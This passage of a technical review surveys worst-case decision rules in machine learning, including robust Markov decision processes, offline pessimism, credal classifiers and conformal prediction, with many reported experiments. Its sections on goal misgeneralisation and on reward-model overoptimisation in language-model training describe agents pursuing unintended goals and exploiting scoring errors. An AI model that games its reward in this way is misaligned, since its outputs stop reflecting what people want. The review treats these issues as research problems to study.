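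A credal set that also allowed for sudden changes could stop the maximin player much sooner, but a precise player could include the same possibility in its prior. In either case, the designer would have to think of that possibility first. These simulations involve only two arms or one coin, so the researchers could write down every relevant possibility by hand. The designers of a large learned system cannot do that, so they would have to obtain the credal set another way, such as by training several models and treating their disagreements as ambiguity.

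## Reinforcement learning experiments with worst-case training

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. Developers often train it in a simulator or on records of past behaviour, because real-world mistakes can do too much harm. Both give only an estimate of how the real environment behaves, so designers who want to train for the worst case build a credal set around that estimate.

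### Robust Markov decision processes

In a *Markov decision process*, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each of those probability distributions with a credal set. Garud Iyengar published a theory of such problems in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits them with the first efficient way to do the central calculation.

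Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, γ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and U(s, a) the set of distributions over the next state s'. The *robust Bellman equation* is:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min { E_P(V(s')) : P in U(s, a) } ]

V(s) is the best lower expectation that the agent can achieve from state s. A computer can start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge to the only solution. If each set contains only one distribution, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation.

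The robust Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is rectangularity, the property that Epstein and Schneider used to keep an agent's plans consistent, and it can make the agent much too cautious. Suppose a drone flies east to deliver a parcel and then flies back, and the wind blows either east or west all day. A headwind gives the drone a 20% chance of crashing on that leg, and a tailwind gives it none. A safe return is worth 10 and a crash −30. The drone meets a headwind on exactly one leg, so the trip is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But the equation allows a headwind on both legs. Ignoring discounting, it values the return leg at 2 and the whole trip at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 30 = −4.4, so the drone stays at home.

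Without rectangularity, the problem becomes much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that even computing the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, and that the best policy may have to depend on the history as well as the current state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proves that dynamic programming works in general only if nature can choose separately in each state. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews attempts to relax the rectangularity assumption, which it describes as conservative.

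*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Among the policies with the best worst case, the agent chooses one for which no other policy does at least as well under every distribution and better under at least one. For example, if two routes are equally bad in a storm, it takes the one that is faster in calm weather. But the agent never accepts a lower worst-case value, so the drone would still stay at home.

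### Sets built around an estimate

Most designers include every distribution within some distance of the estimate in the set, and *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) links such sets to Knightian uncertainty. The resulting guarantee depends on the set containing the true model. Grand-Clément's notes imply that if a method of building sets from data captures the true model 95% of the time, the agent's policy will earn at least its calculated worst-case value with at least 95% probability.

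KL divergence is a common measure of distance between distributions. If the estimate gives a collision zero probability, so does every distribution within a finite KL divergence of it. A set defined this way can include distributions that make a known danger more likely, but none that add a danger the estimate leaves out.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a standard formula for the worst case over such a set. If Q is the estimate and ε the largest divergence allowed, then:

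min { E_P(V) : KL(P, Q) ≤ ε } = max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) ln E_Q(e^(−ηV)) − ε/η }

For a fixed η, the right-hand side ranks options as a risk-averse precise agent would, using the same exponential utility function that Forethought recommends. The two agents aren't identical, because the best η varies from one option to another. But risk aversion with a single distribution might do nearly as well as a KL set, so an experiment that finds a benefit from a KL set doesn't show that ambiguity aversion produced it.

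### Worst-case training and random variation

*Domain randomisation* is the usual way to prepare a robot for conditions that differ from the simulator. At the start of each training episode, the simulator randomly draws quantities such as friction and mass from a range, and the agent learns to do well on average. If the draws are uniform, the agent is a precise agent with a uniform prior over the range. Comparing it with an agent trained for the worst point in the same range therefore tests the decision rule while holding the range of possibilities fixed. The trap bandit experiment did not include this comparison.

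*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with five simulated robots. Each robot had three uncertain quantities, with ranges taken from earlier work. For a two-legged walker, they were friction (0.1 to 4.0, normally 0.7) and the masses of the torso and thigh. M2TD3, the worst-case method, trains an adversary to find the values at which the agent is expected to do worst. Two other methods, RARL and NR-MDP, also use adversaries. In RARL, the adversary applies disturbing forces to the robot, and in NR-MDP, it interferes with the robot's actions.

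Zouitine and colleagues ran each method ten times and scaled the scores so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1:

| Training | Worst-case score | Average score over the range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The precise agent got about half of M2TD3's improvement in the worst case and did better on average. M2TD3's worst-case advantage is uncertain, because the scores varied by more than 1 from run to run. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, domain randomisation scored slightly higher in the worst case too (1.07 against 1). Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is so stable that it needs little caution. They measured only reward, not falls or damage, and tested the agents only within the ranges used in training.

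The poor scores of RARL and NR-MDP show that an agent trained against an adversary can still fail to follow the maximin rule successfully. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), which introduced M2TD3, adapted RARL to the same set and objective, so the two methods differed mainly in how they searched for a solution. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports worst-case scores for a four-legged robot with two uncertain masses. M2TD3 scored 4.13, domain randomisation 1.64 and RARL −1.77. M2TD3 and RARL both aimed to improve the worst case, but M2TD3 did better than the precise agent trained with domain randomisation and RARL did worse, which suggests that the quality of the search can matter more than the decision rule.

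Some methods fall between varying conditions at random and using an adversary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes one that learns which simulated conditions change the agent's behaviour most and trains on those more often. Ordinary *regularisation*, which discourages a learner from fitting its training conditions too closely, can also make an agent more robust. Zouitine and colleagues note that SAC, a popular algorithm, is robust without an explicit set of models because it rewards some randomness in the agent's actions.

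### Outside the training range

Kim and Sreenath counted crashes when conditions fell outside the set. Their simulated drone had to carry a load on a cable along a planned path. It trained with loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m, then flew with a 0.5 kg load on a 1 m cable, in disturbances up to twice as strong as in training.

Their method, RAPO, starts from an ensemble of simulators with different physical properties. It trains more often on the simulators where the agent does badly, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the original mix. It also lowers its estimate of each action's future value, using the formula above. Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with PPO, a standard algorithm, and with EPOpt, which trains on the worst-performing share of environments.

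| Training | Crashes outside range | Error outside range (cm) | Error within range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

This is some of the best evidence for a limited form of pessimism, since RAPO flew more safely outside the range and almost as accurately within it. But the crash test used only 20 flights, and 12% and 16% of 20 aren't whole numbers, so it's somewhat unclear how the rates were calculated. Even with no crashes in 20 flights, the true crash rate could be as high as about 14%. The errors cover only successful flights, which makes the methods that crashed more look better than they were.

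A further test on a walking robot helps isolate the effect of pessimism. Kim and Sreenath measured the robot's reward, but not how often it fell, as its mass, friction and other properties moved outside the range. Reward dropped fastest when they removed both the reweighting of simulators and the lowered value estimates, which left ordinary training on a random mix of the same simulators. Removing either part alone also made the robot less robust.

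The drone's new load was heavier and its new cable longer than any it had trained with, which is plausibly why extra practice at the difficult end of the training range helped. That practice might not help with a different kind of change, such as a damaged propeller.

Other robust methods have performed less well. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which noise or changing conditions can affect what the agent observes, what it does and how its environment responds. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied or the robot's body changed shape, even though these changes also occurred during training.

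Gu and colleagues measured reward and safety costs for CRPO and PCRPO, two algorithms that try to keep safety costs within limits. Adding random noise to the robot's actions or cost readings quickly made CRPO worse, but PCRPO performed better with noise than without it. Neither algorithm takes the worst case over a credal set, so PCRPO's improvement probably came from noise acting as a regulariser.

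### When caution does more harm than good

In 2003, Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. In their survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández (2015) list his work among methods that judge a policy by its worst outcome, as maximin does when the credal set contains every distribution.

Gaskett's alternative calculates the value of the next state by giving a weight of β to the worst action the agent could take there and 1 − β to the best. If those actions are worth −100 and 10, the next state is worth 10 when β is 0, −100 when β is 1, and 4.5 when β is 0.05. This is the same compromise that Appel suggested for the meteor, and it has the same drawback. The 2022 paper on M2TD3 also includes a softer version of the algorithm, which protects less against the worst case but does better on average.

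A precise agent can also become too cautious if its training range is too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges for a humanoid robot trained with domain randomisation. The robot's error in matching a requested forward speed was 0.35 m/s with a narrow range, 0.20 m/s with a medium one and 0.27 m/s with a wide one. Its sideways speed and turning hardly differed across the ranges. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained for very different conditions may favour actions that are safe in all of them, even on a robot that is working normally. It recommends measuring the robot first, then varying only what remains uncertain.

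The training range doesn't always have to include the new conditions. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) finds that narrow randomisation worked well in a task where a robot finger spins an object, although the test conditions lay outside the training range. Broader randomisation reduced performance for several combinations of algorithm and task. Like the humanoid comparison, these experiments varied the width of a precise agent's prior, and they measured how well the robot did its task, not how safely.

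Agents that learn to predict danger directly can also be too cautious. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues observe in *Safe But Not Sorry* that existing methods often produce overly conservative policies, and propose adjusting the agent's caution to how uncertain its safety predictions are.

### Pessimism about a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from existing records, such as those of a hospital's past treatments, and cannot try anything new during training. If it simply picks the action with the highest average, it will often pick one that did well by luck in a few trials. Pessimistic algorithms therefore subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials, n, grows. With a penalty of 1/√n:

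- An action that averaged 0.9 over 4 trials scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
- An action that averaged 0.7 over 100 trials scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

The agent chooses the second action, which is more familiar. If the first action had kept its average over 12 trials, the agent would have chosen it instead, but an offline agent cannot run the other eight trials. An agent that can experiment often adds the bonus instead of subtracting it, as the robust bandit algorithms effectively do. The scores would then be 1.4 for the first action and 0.8 for the second, so the agent would try the first.

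The penalty has the same effect as applying the maximin rule to a credal set in which each action's true average can be up to 1/√n above or below its observed average. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended the idea to decisions with several steps by subtracting a penalty at each step. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the resulting policy avoids actions that appear rarely in the data, even if they are very good.

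Some methods called pessimistic do not use a credal set, even implicitly. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that conservative Q-learning, a popular algorithm, in effect penalises an action by π/β − 1, where π is how often the agent would take the action in a given situation and β is how often the action appears in the data for that situation. If the agent would take it 90% of the time and the data contain it 30% of the time, the penalty is 2, whether the dataset has a hundred records or a million. The penalty is therefore closer to a regulariser that keeps the agent near the behaviour in the data than to a set of models that narrows with evidence.

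Pessimism is also not always the best choice. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that in offline bandit problems, pessimistic, optimistic and greedy rules are all optimal by a standard worst-case measure, and any of them can do best in a particular case. Pessimism does well when the data contain many trials of good actions. But if the data contain 100 trials of an action that averaged 0.3 and one trial of an action that paid 0.9, the pessimistic agent scores them 0.2 and −0.1 and chooses the first, which may well be worse.

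### Safe behaviour from the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested offline pessimism with wrong rewards in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents on robot tasks, and for some they replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers or its negative. Some of these agents still learned to do the task well, and a one-legged hopping robot stayed upright for longer than it had under the policy that produced the data.

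Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world that contains a key and some lava. In the data, the records of agents that touched the lava end early, while those of agents that reached the key could continue indefinitely. A pessimistic agent gives a low value to situations missing from the data, so it prefers long records to short ones and heads for the key whatever reward it is given. An agent that simply imitated the data failed, so the effect depends on planning to stay within the data.

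The effect disappeared when the data didn't favour good behaviour. On HalfCheetah, all the records had the same length, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitators. Data from a more varied mix of policies also made the agents more sensitive to the reward, because they had more ways to stay within the data. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour bad behaviour, even the correct reward may not lead to good behaviour.

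The experiments compared algorithms with different amounts of pessimism, but didn't switch pessimism on and off within one algorithm. ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, kept the hopping and walking robots upright for longer. With conservative Q-learning and with IQL, which has no explicit pessimism, the robots often stayed up only about as long as those in the data.

Li and colleagues also measured safety violations in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark that records a cost for unsafe behaviour. They trained ATAC and PSPI, without any special safety rules, on data from which they had deleted every step with a cost. The agents performed about as well as the best specialised safe-learning algorithm for each task, and had low costs except in tasks that involved moving in a circle. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. The safety came from the data as well as from pessimism,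 because someone had to identify and remove the unsafe steps.

### Minimax regret and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze gets a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, and keep doing so when the cheese is elsewhere. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

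*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with training that minimises the agent's largest regret in any maze. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for that maze.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training method that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce it. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same mouse could lose almost all of the possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can't happen with minimax regret. A mouse that sees the whole maze could in principle have no regret in any maze, so one within 0.01 of the best possible worst case has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze.

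The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of mazes that could reveal the wrong goal. With domain randomisation, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the three kinds until that share reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached about 1%. The regret-based methods search for mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In the kind where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods taught the right goal when 1% of mazes could reveal the wrong one. The strongest method, which could edit mazes and was given the best possible score for each, taught the right goal in all three kinds even when only one maze in 100,000 could reveal the wrong one.

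In practice the best possible score is usually unknown, and methods that had to estimate it did worse. In one kind of maze, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Chests are plentiful in most training mazes, so the mouse can learn to value keys for their own sake. The editing method with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation in these mazes, because its poor estimates made it choose the wrong ones for training. Regret-based training also couldn't correct a wrong goal that no training maze revealed, unless the edits could create a maze that did.

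These results don't support maximin in particular. If the cheese is walled off in some mazes, every policy scores 0 there, so the worst case is the same whatever the mouse learns, as in the meteor example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the highest worst-case return can therefore leave the wrong goal in place. Such mazes don't affect minimax regret, because no policy could have done better in them.

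The benefit also does not depend on imprecise beliefs. Domain randomisation taught the right goal too, once enough training mazes distinguished it from the wrong one, so a precise agent can learn the right goal from a better mix of mazes. The adversary helps by finding those mazes without the designer having to know what the wrong goal might be. This approach relies on a reward that remains correct in rare mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may fail in such cases. They measured return, not safety violations, and all their test mazes belonged to the family that the theorem covers.

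## Experiments with predictors that output sets of probabilities

In most of the robot experiments, designers chose the range of conditions by hand. A system that reads medical scans would need a new credal set for every scan. A *credal predictor* is a learned model that outputs a credal set for each input.

### How a network can produce a credal set

One method is to train several networks on the same data and use the spread of their predictions. If three networks output probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for a tumour, the credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.4. This multiplies the compute needed for training, and the networks may all make the same mistake.

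Another method, the naive credal classifier, uses several priors. It extends *naive Bayes*, a simple classifier that treats the features of a case as independent once the class is known. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the credal version replaces the single probabilities in naive Bayes with sets. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) instead trains networks to assign belief to groups of classes, such as "cat or dog". The width of the resulting credal set measures the network's epistemic uncertainty.

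Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build the set from every distribution that explains the nearby training data almost as well as the best one does. Their method, CreWare, needs only one trained network:

1. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features.
2. CreWare gives each training image a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how close its features are to those of the new image.
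3. It adds up the weights for each class. Each class's share of the total weight, e, is its probability in the best local estimate, p̂.
4. It keeps every distribution p that makes the local evidence at least α times as likely as p̂ does.

The last step is equivalent to a limit on KL divergence:

KL(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e

If α is 0.95 and all the nearby training images show healthy cells, the lowest probability of "healthy" in the set is 0.95^(1/e). This is 0.995 if the total weight e is 10, 0.60 if it is 0.1, and 0.006 if it is 0.01. The estimate p̂ is the same in all three cases, so only the width of the set shows how little evidence there is.

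### Whether the sets widen when they should

Löhr and colleagues trained networks on images of blood cells and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption got worse, the networks became less accurate and CreWare's sets grew much wider, but the sets from six other credal predictors barely widened. A maximin agent that relied on one of those six would have become only slightly more cautious as its predictions became less accurate.

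They also tested whether the sets could distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Each score below is the probability that an unfamiliar image produces more uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ensemble method takes the lowest and highest probabilities from ten networks.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | CreWare | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Other kinds of object | 0.931 | 0.918 |
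| Everyday objects | House numbers | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| Blood cells | Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 0.906 | 0.773 |
| Blood cells | Breast scans | 0.983 | 0.025 |

The ensemble's uncertainty was almost always lower for breast scans than for the blood cells it was trained on. Ten networks can give similar predictions for an image even when none of them was trained on that kind of image.

Part of CreWare's advantage comes from its design, which directly measures the distance between a new image and the training data. A precise classifier could use the same distance to raise an alarm, but the comparison included only credal predictors. CreWare also depends on the features the network has learned. If the network gives a new hazard almost the same features as something harmless and common, CreWare's set of probabilities will be narrow and wrong. Löhr and colleagues say this dependence needs closer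 study.

A wide set can still leave out the true distribution. On the images of everyday objects, Löhr and colleagues checked how often the set contained the distribution of labels that people had given an image. CreWare did about as well as its competitors for sets of similar width. They leave open whether credal sets like theirs can have a formal guarantee of coverage.

### Applying maximin to the worst losses

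*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level τ is the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. If 90 patients in 100 lose nothing and ten lose 100, the average loss is 10. The CVaR at τ = 0.2 is 50, because the worst 20 cases comprise ten losses of 100 and ten of zero. For a loss L:

CVaR(L) = min over v of { v + (1/τ) × E[max(L − v, 0)] }

The best v is roughly the point at which the worst share of losses begins. An agent that minimises CVaR under a single distribution is risk-averse. Löhr and colleagues add ambiguity aversion by taking the worst case over the credal set C:

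choose a to minimise [ max { E_P[max(L(a) − v, 0)] : P in C } ]

The value of v is chosen using data held back from training. If the set contains only one distribution, the agent is an ordinary risk-averse agent. If τ is 1, the rule reduces to maximin on expected loss.

For example, suppose sending a patient home has a loss of 0 if they are healthy and 20 if they have sepsis, while intensive care has a loss of 8 if they are healthy and 2 if they have sepsis. With v = 2, a risk-averse agent that puts the probability of sepsis at 0.1 scores sending the patient home at 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 and intensive care at 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, so it sends them home. If the probability could be anything from 0.02 to 0.4, the worst scores are 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 for sending them home and 6 × 0.98 = 5.88 for intensive care, so the agent chooses intensive care.

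### Corrupted images and simulated patients

Löhr and colleagues tested the full method on tissue slides at five levels of corruption. They scored each forecast by its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9. At every level of corruption, the method's CVaR was as low as or lower than that of two risk-averse methods that train a single precise network on its worst losses. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

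Shrinking the credal set to the single estimate p̂ gave the best average loss on clean images but a higher CVaR, and losses rose quickly as the images became more corrupted. This is good evidence that the set helped. But a predictor that gives every class the same probability also has a low CVaR, although it is useless for diagnosis. The set's advantage also grew less with corruption under the Brier score, which limits the penalty for one confident mistake.

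In a simulated hospital, the agent could send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Some patients with sepsis had unusual symptoms, and the training data contained only about six of these 120 or so patients. Compared with an agent that minimised expected cost, CreWare with the tail-loss rule reduced CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the average cost from 1.63 to 1.97. The same rule with a point estimate or with an ensemble's credal set also reduced CVaR, but at roughly three times the average cost, because it admitted nearly everyone to intensive care.

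With 30 of the unusual patients in the training data, the ensemble did slightly better than CreWare (6.36 against 6.49), and the agent that minimised expected cost improved to 7.4. The simulation suited CreWare because most of the underrepresented patients looked unlike anyone else, so CreWare gave them wider sets. It would give a narrow set to a patient with a rare illness who looked exactly like a healthy person.

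### The driving task

The clearest test of what a credal set adds is a driving task that Löhr and colleagues built on a small grid. A car can reach its goal in 8 steps by a shortcut through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or in 26 steps by a safe detour. The chance of a crash on the shortcut is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The average reward is 20.4 for the shortcut and 14 for the detour, so an agent that knew the probabilities and maximised expected reward would take the shortcut.

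The agents have to plan from records. These contain 1,000 uneventful observations of each safe cell, but only k observations of each hazard cell, where k runs from 1 to 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents on 150 sets of records, with 1,000 drives for each set:

| Beliefs about crashes | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Best average reward | Nearly always takes the shortcut and crashes in about 27% of drives |
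| Point estimate | Best CVaR, τ = 0.1 | Takes the shortcut for as long as no crash has been recorded |
| Credal set | Best worst-case CVaR, τ = 0.1 | Always takes the detour and never crashes |

The point estimate is the share of observations that ended in a crash, so a cell with one observation and no crash gets an estimate of zero. The risk-averse agent concentrates on the worst tenth of the drives it expects, but if it expects no crashes, the worst tenth contains none either. With one observation per cell, a given path through three hazard cells has a 73% chance of having no recorded crashes.

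The credal agent keeps every crash probability that makes the records at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting one does. For a cell with no recorded crashes, the highest probability it keeps is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The agent therefore treats the shortcut as dangerous before anyone has crashed there. The two risk-averse agents have the same aim, so the difference between them comes from replacing the point estimate with a set.

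Part of the credal agent's caution comes from risk aversion. If an agent that used maximin on expected reward knew that each hazard cell had a 10% chance of a crash, it would take the shortcut, because the shortcut has a higher expected reward. The credal agent avoids the shortcut even then, because the worst tenth of drives all end in crashes. Löhr and colleagues did not test a maximin agent without CVaR.

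Löhr and colleagues also omitted a precise agent with a sensible prior. An agent that began by treating every crash probability as equally likely would estimate a hazard cell's crash probability at 1/3 after one observation without a crash and at 1/10 after eight. With the same CVaR target, it would expect the worst tenth of drives on the shortcut to end in crashes, so it would take the detour too. The experiment therefore shows that a credal set is safer than an estimate that treats a short record without crashes as proof of safety, but not that safety requires a credal set. The driving task also didn't test a 2023 method by Rigter and colleagues that combines risk aversion with an ordinary probability distribution over models, although Löhr and colleagues name it as the closest to theirs.

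The credal agent's safety also depends on its data because, as Löhr and colleagues note, it prefers the detour only if the records cover it well enough. With 1,000 observations of each safe cell, the highest plausible chance of a crash on the detour is 4.6%. With 100, it would be about 38%, and the worst tenth of outcomes on every route would include crashes. A crash late on the detour scores worse than one on the shortcut because the car has already used more steps, so the agent would take the shortcut.

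A second purpose-built map, with 8,126 open cells, gave similar results. The shortcut crossed twelve hazard cells and had a 13.5% chance of a crash. The risk-averse agent with point estimates always took the shortcut when it had 67 or fewer observations per hazard cell, and reliably avoided it only with 167 or more. The credal agent always took the detour.

### Abstaining on difficult cases

A credal classifier can also return several classes instead of one. The naive credal classifier does this when maximality leaves more than one class, and a person or a system that uses more resources can then decide between them.

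Abstaining is useful if a precise classifier would have done badly on the same cases. *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets* (Corani and Zaffalon, 2008) tested this on 18 data sets, and *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) tested two more-advanced classifiers on 40. The accuracy figures are for the precise version of each classifier.

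| Classifier | Share of cases where the credal version abstains | Precise accuracy when the credal version commits | Precise accuracy when it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 9% | 83% | 48% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 6% | 83% | 52% |
| Compression-based averaging | 1% | 82% | 47% |

A precise classifier can also abstain when its own probability is low, so a credal classifier needs to catch unreliable answers that this rule misses. Corani and Zaffalon found that the credal version of naive Bayes did so. Among cases where naive Bayes gave its answer a probability above 90%, the credal version abstained on 1.5%. Naive Bayes was right in only 54% of those cases, compared with 94% of the rest, because its high probabilities there depended heavily on the prior.

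More recent work compares credal methods with precise measures of uncertainty. Robustness quantification measures how far a classifier's probabilities could move before its answer changed. *Robustness quantification* (2025) reports that this measure still worked well with small training sets and shifted data, whereas the precise measures got worse. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, also found that it could outperform the precise measures on standard benchmarks, whether or not the data had shifted.

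The value of abstaining depends on how much credit a partial answer receives. When the compression-based classifier abstained, it returned two classes on average, and the right one was among them 95% of the time. If a correct pair receives half a point, the classifier scores about 0.475 per case, almost the same as the 0.47 its precise version scores by guessing. Corani and Antonucci argue that a risk-averse user should give a correct pair between 0.65 and 0.8 points, because the score from a reliable partial answer varies less than the score from a guess. The classifier's score then rises to between 0.62 and 0.76. The benefit of abstaining therefore comes from the user's attitude to risk, or from having someone who can resolve the case.

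A classifier that makes very weak assumptions can abstain too often. Corani and Zaffalon also tested a version that considers every possible value for missing data. With 5% of values missing at random, it abstained on 67% of cases, although naive Bayes got 74% of those right. On one data set with more missing values, it abstained on about 99% of cases, and naive Bayes got 81% of those right.

The same caution helped when Corani and Zaffalon hid different kinds of record in the training and test data. Naive Bayes was 88% accurate in a standard check on the training data but 71% accurate on the test data. The cautious version abstained on 45% of test cases and was right in 99% of the others. Naive Bayes got 37% of the cases the cautious version skipped right, which is worse than guessing between the two classes.

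### Prediction sets and risk-averse decisions

A *prediction set* lists possible outcomes, such as "normal or COVID-19", without probabilities. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that such sets are the right summary for an agent that maximises its *value at risk*, the utility it can count on with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

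Suppose an X-ray has a 97% chance of being normal and a 3% chance of showing COVID-19. Doing nothing has a utility of 10 if the patient is well and 0 if they have COVID-19, while ordering further tests has a utility of 4 if they are well and 8 if they have COVID-19. An agent that accepts a 5% chance of a worse result can leave COVID-19 out of its set of outcomes, so it chooses to do nothing. An agent that accepts only a 2% chance must keep both outcomes. The worst case is then 0 for doing nothing and 4 for further tests, so it orders the tests.

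Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy for value at risk always applies maximin to a well-chosen set of outcomes. If the agent knows only the sets and how often they contain the truth, maximin is also the best rule in the worst case. The agent in the X-ray example knows the probabilities exactly, so its use of maximin reflects risk aversion rather than ambiguity.

The algorithm builds the sets with *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to adjust the sets until they contain the correct answer with a chosen frequency. On chest X-rays, an agent that maximised expected utility did nothing in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The maximin agent did nothing in under 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. These figures depend on the utilities, and a larger penalty for missed cases would also make the agent that maximised expected utility more cautious.

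Unlike CreWare's sets, these come with a guarantee if new cases resemble past ones. But the guarantee applies to all patients taken together, so if 2% of the sets leave out the correct diagnosis, all of those sets could be for patients with the same rare disease. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each diagnosis to future work.

A designer might instead improve a precise predictor until an agent can act on its probabilities directly. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) study a condition called *decision calibration* in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. Roughly, it requires forecasts to be right on average across the cases where they lead the agent to take a particular action. For example, if the agent sends 1,000 patients home and their forecasts average a 2% chance of disease, about 20 of them should have it.

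An agent that trusts decision-calibrated forecasts gets the average utility it expects, because the errors cancel out for each action. This holds under every distribution consistent with the calibration guarantee. Under one of those distributions the forecasts are exactly right, so no policy based on them can do better than trusting them. Trusting the forecasts is therefore the maximin policy, and the agent doesn't need a separate worst-case rule.

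The worst-case rule makes a difference when the guarantee is weaker. In tests on two data sets, it did better than trusting the forecasts after a shift that preserved that guarantee, and only slightly worse when there was no shift.

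## Experiments with pessimistic reward estimates for language models

A medical classifier estimates a fact, such as whether a patient has sepsis. Developers who train a language model have to estimate how highly people would rate an answer, which is less definite. Some researchers train several reward models to predict these ratings, treat them as rival hypotheses about what people want, and train the language model to maximize the lowest of their scores, like the pessimistic agent in the earlier example of five reward models.

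### Why hard optimisation finds errors

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages of training. Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

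If the reward model gives answer y a score of r(y), the standard assumption is:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

An answer that scores 3 should therefore beat one that scores 2 about 73% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

In the last stage, the language model usually maximises its average reward minus the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is the one that imitated people:

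average r(y) − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

The reward model overrates some answers, and a system that searches for high scores tends to find them. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher score than any good answer. The system then returns a bad answer about 0.4% of the time if the model writes four answers, and about 63% of the time if it writes 1,000.

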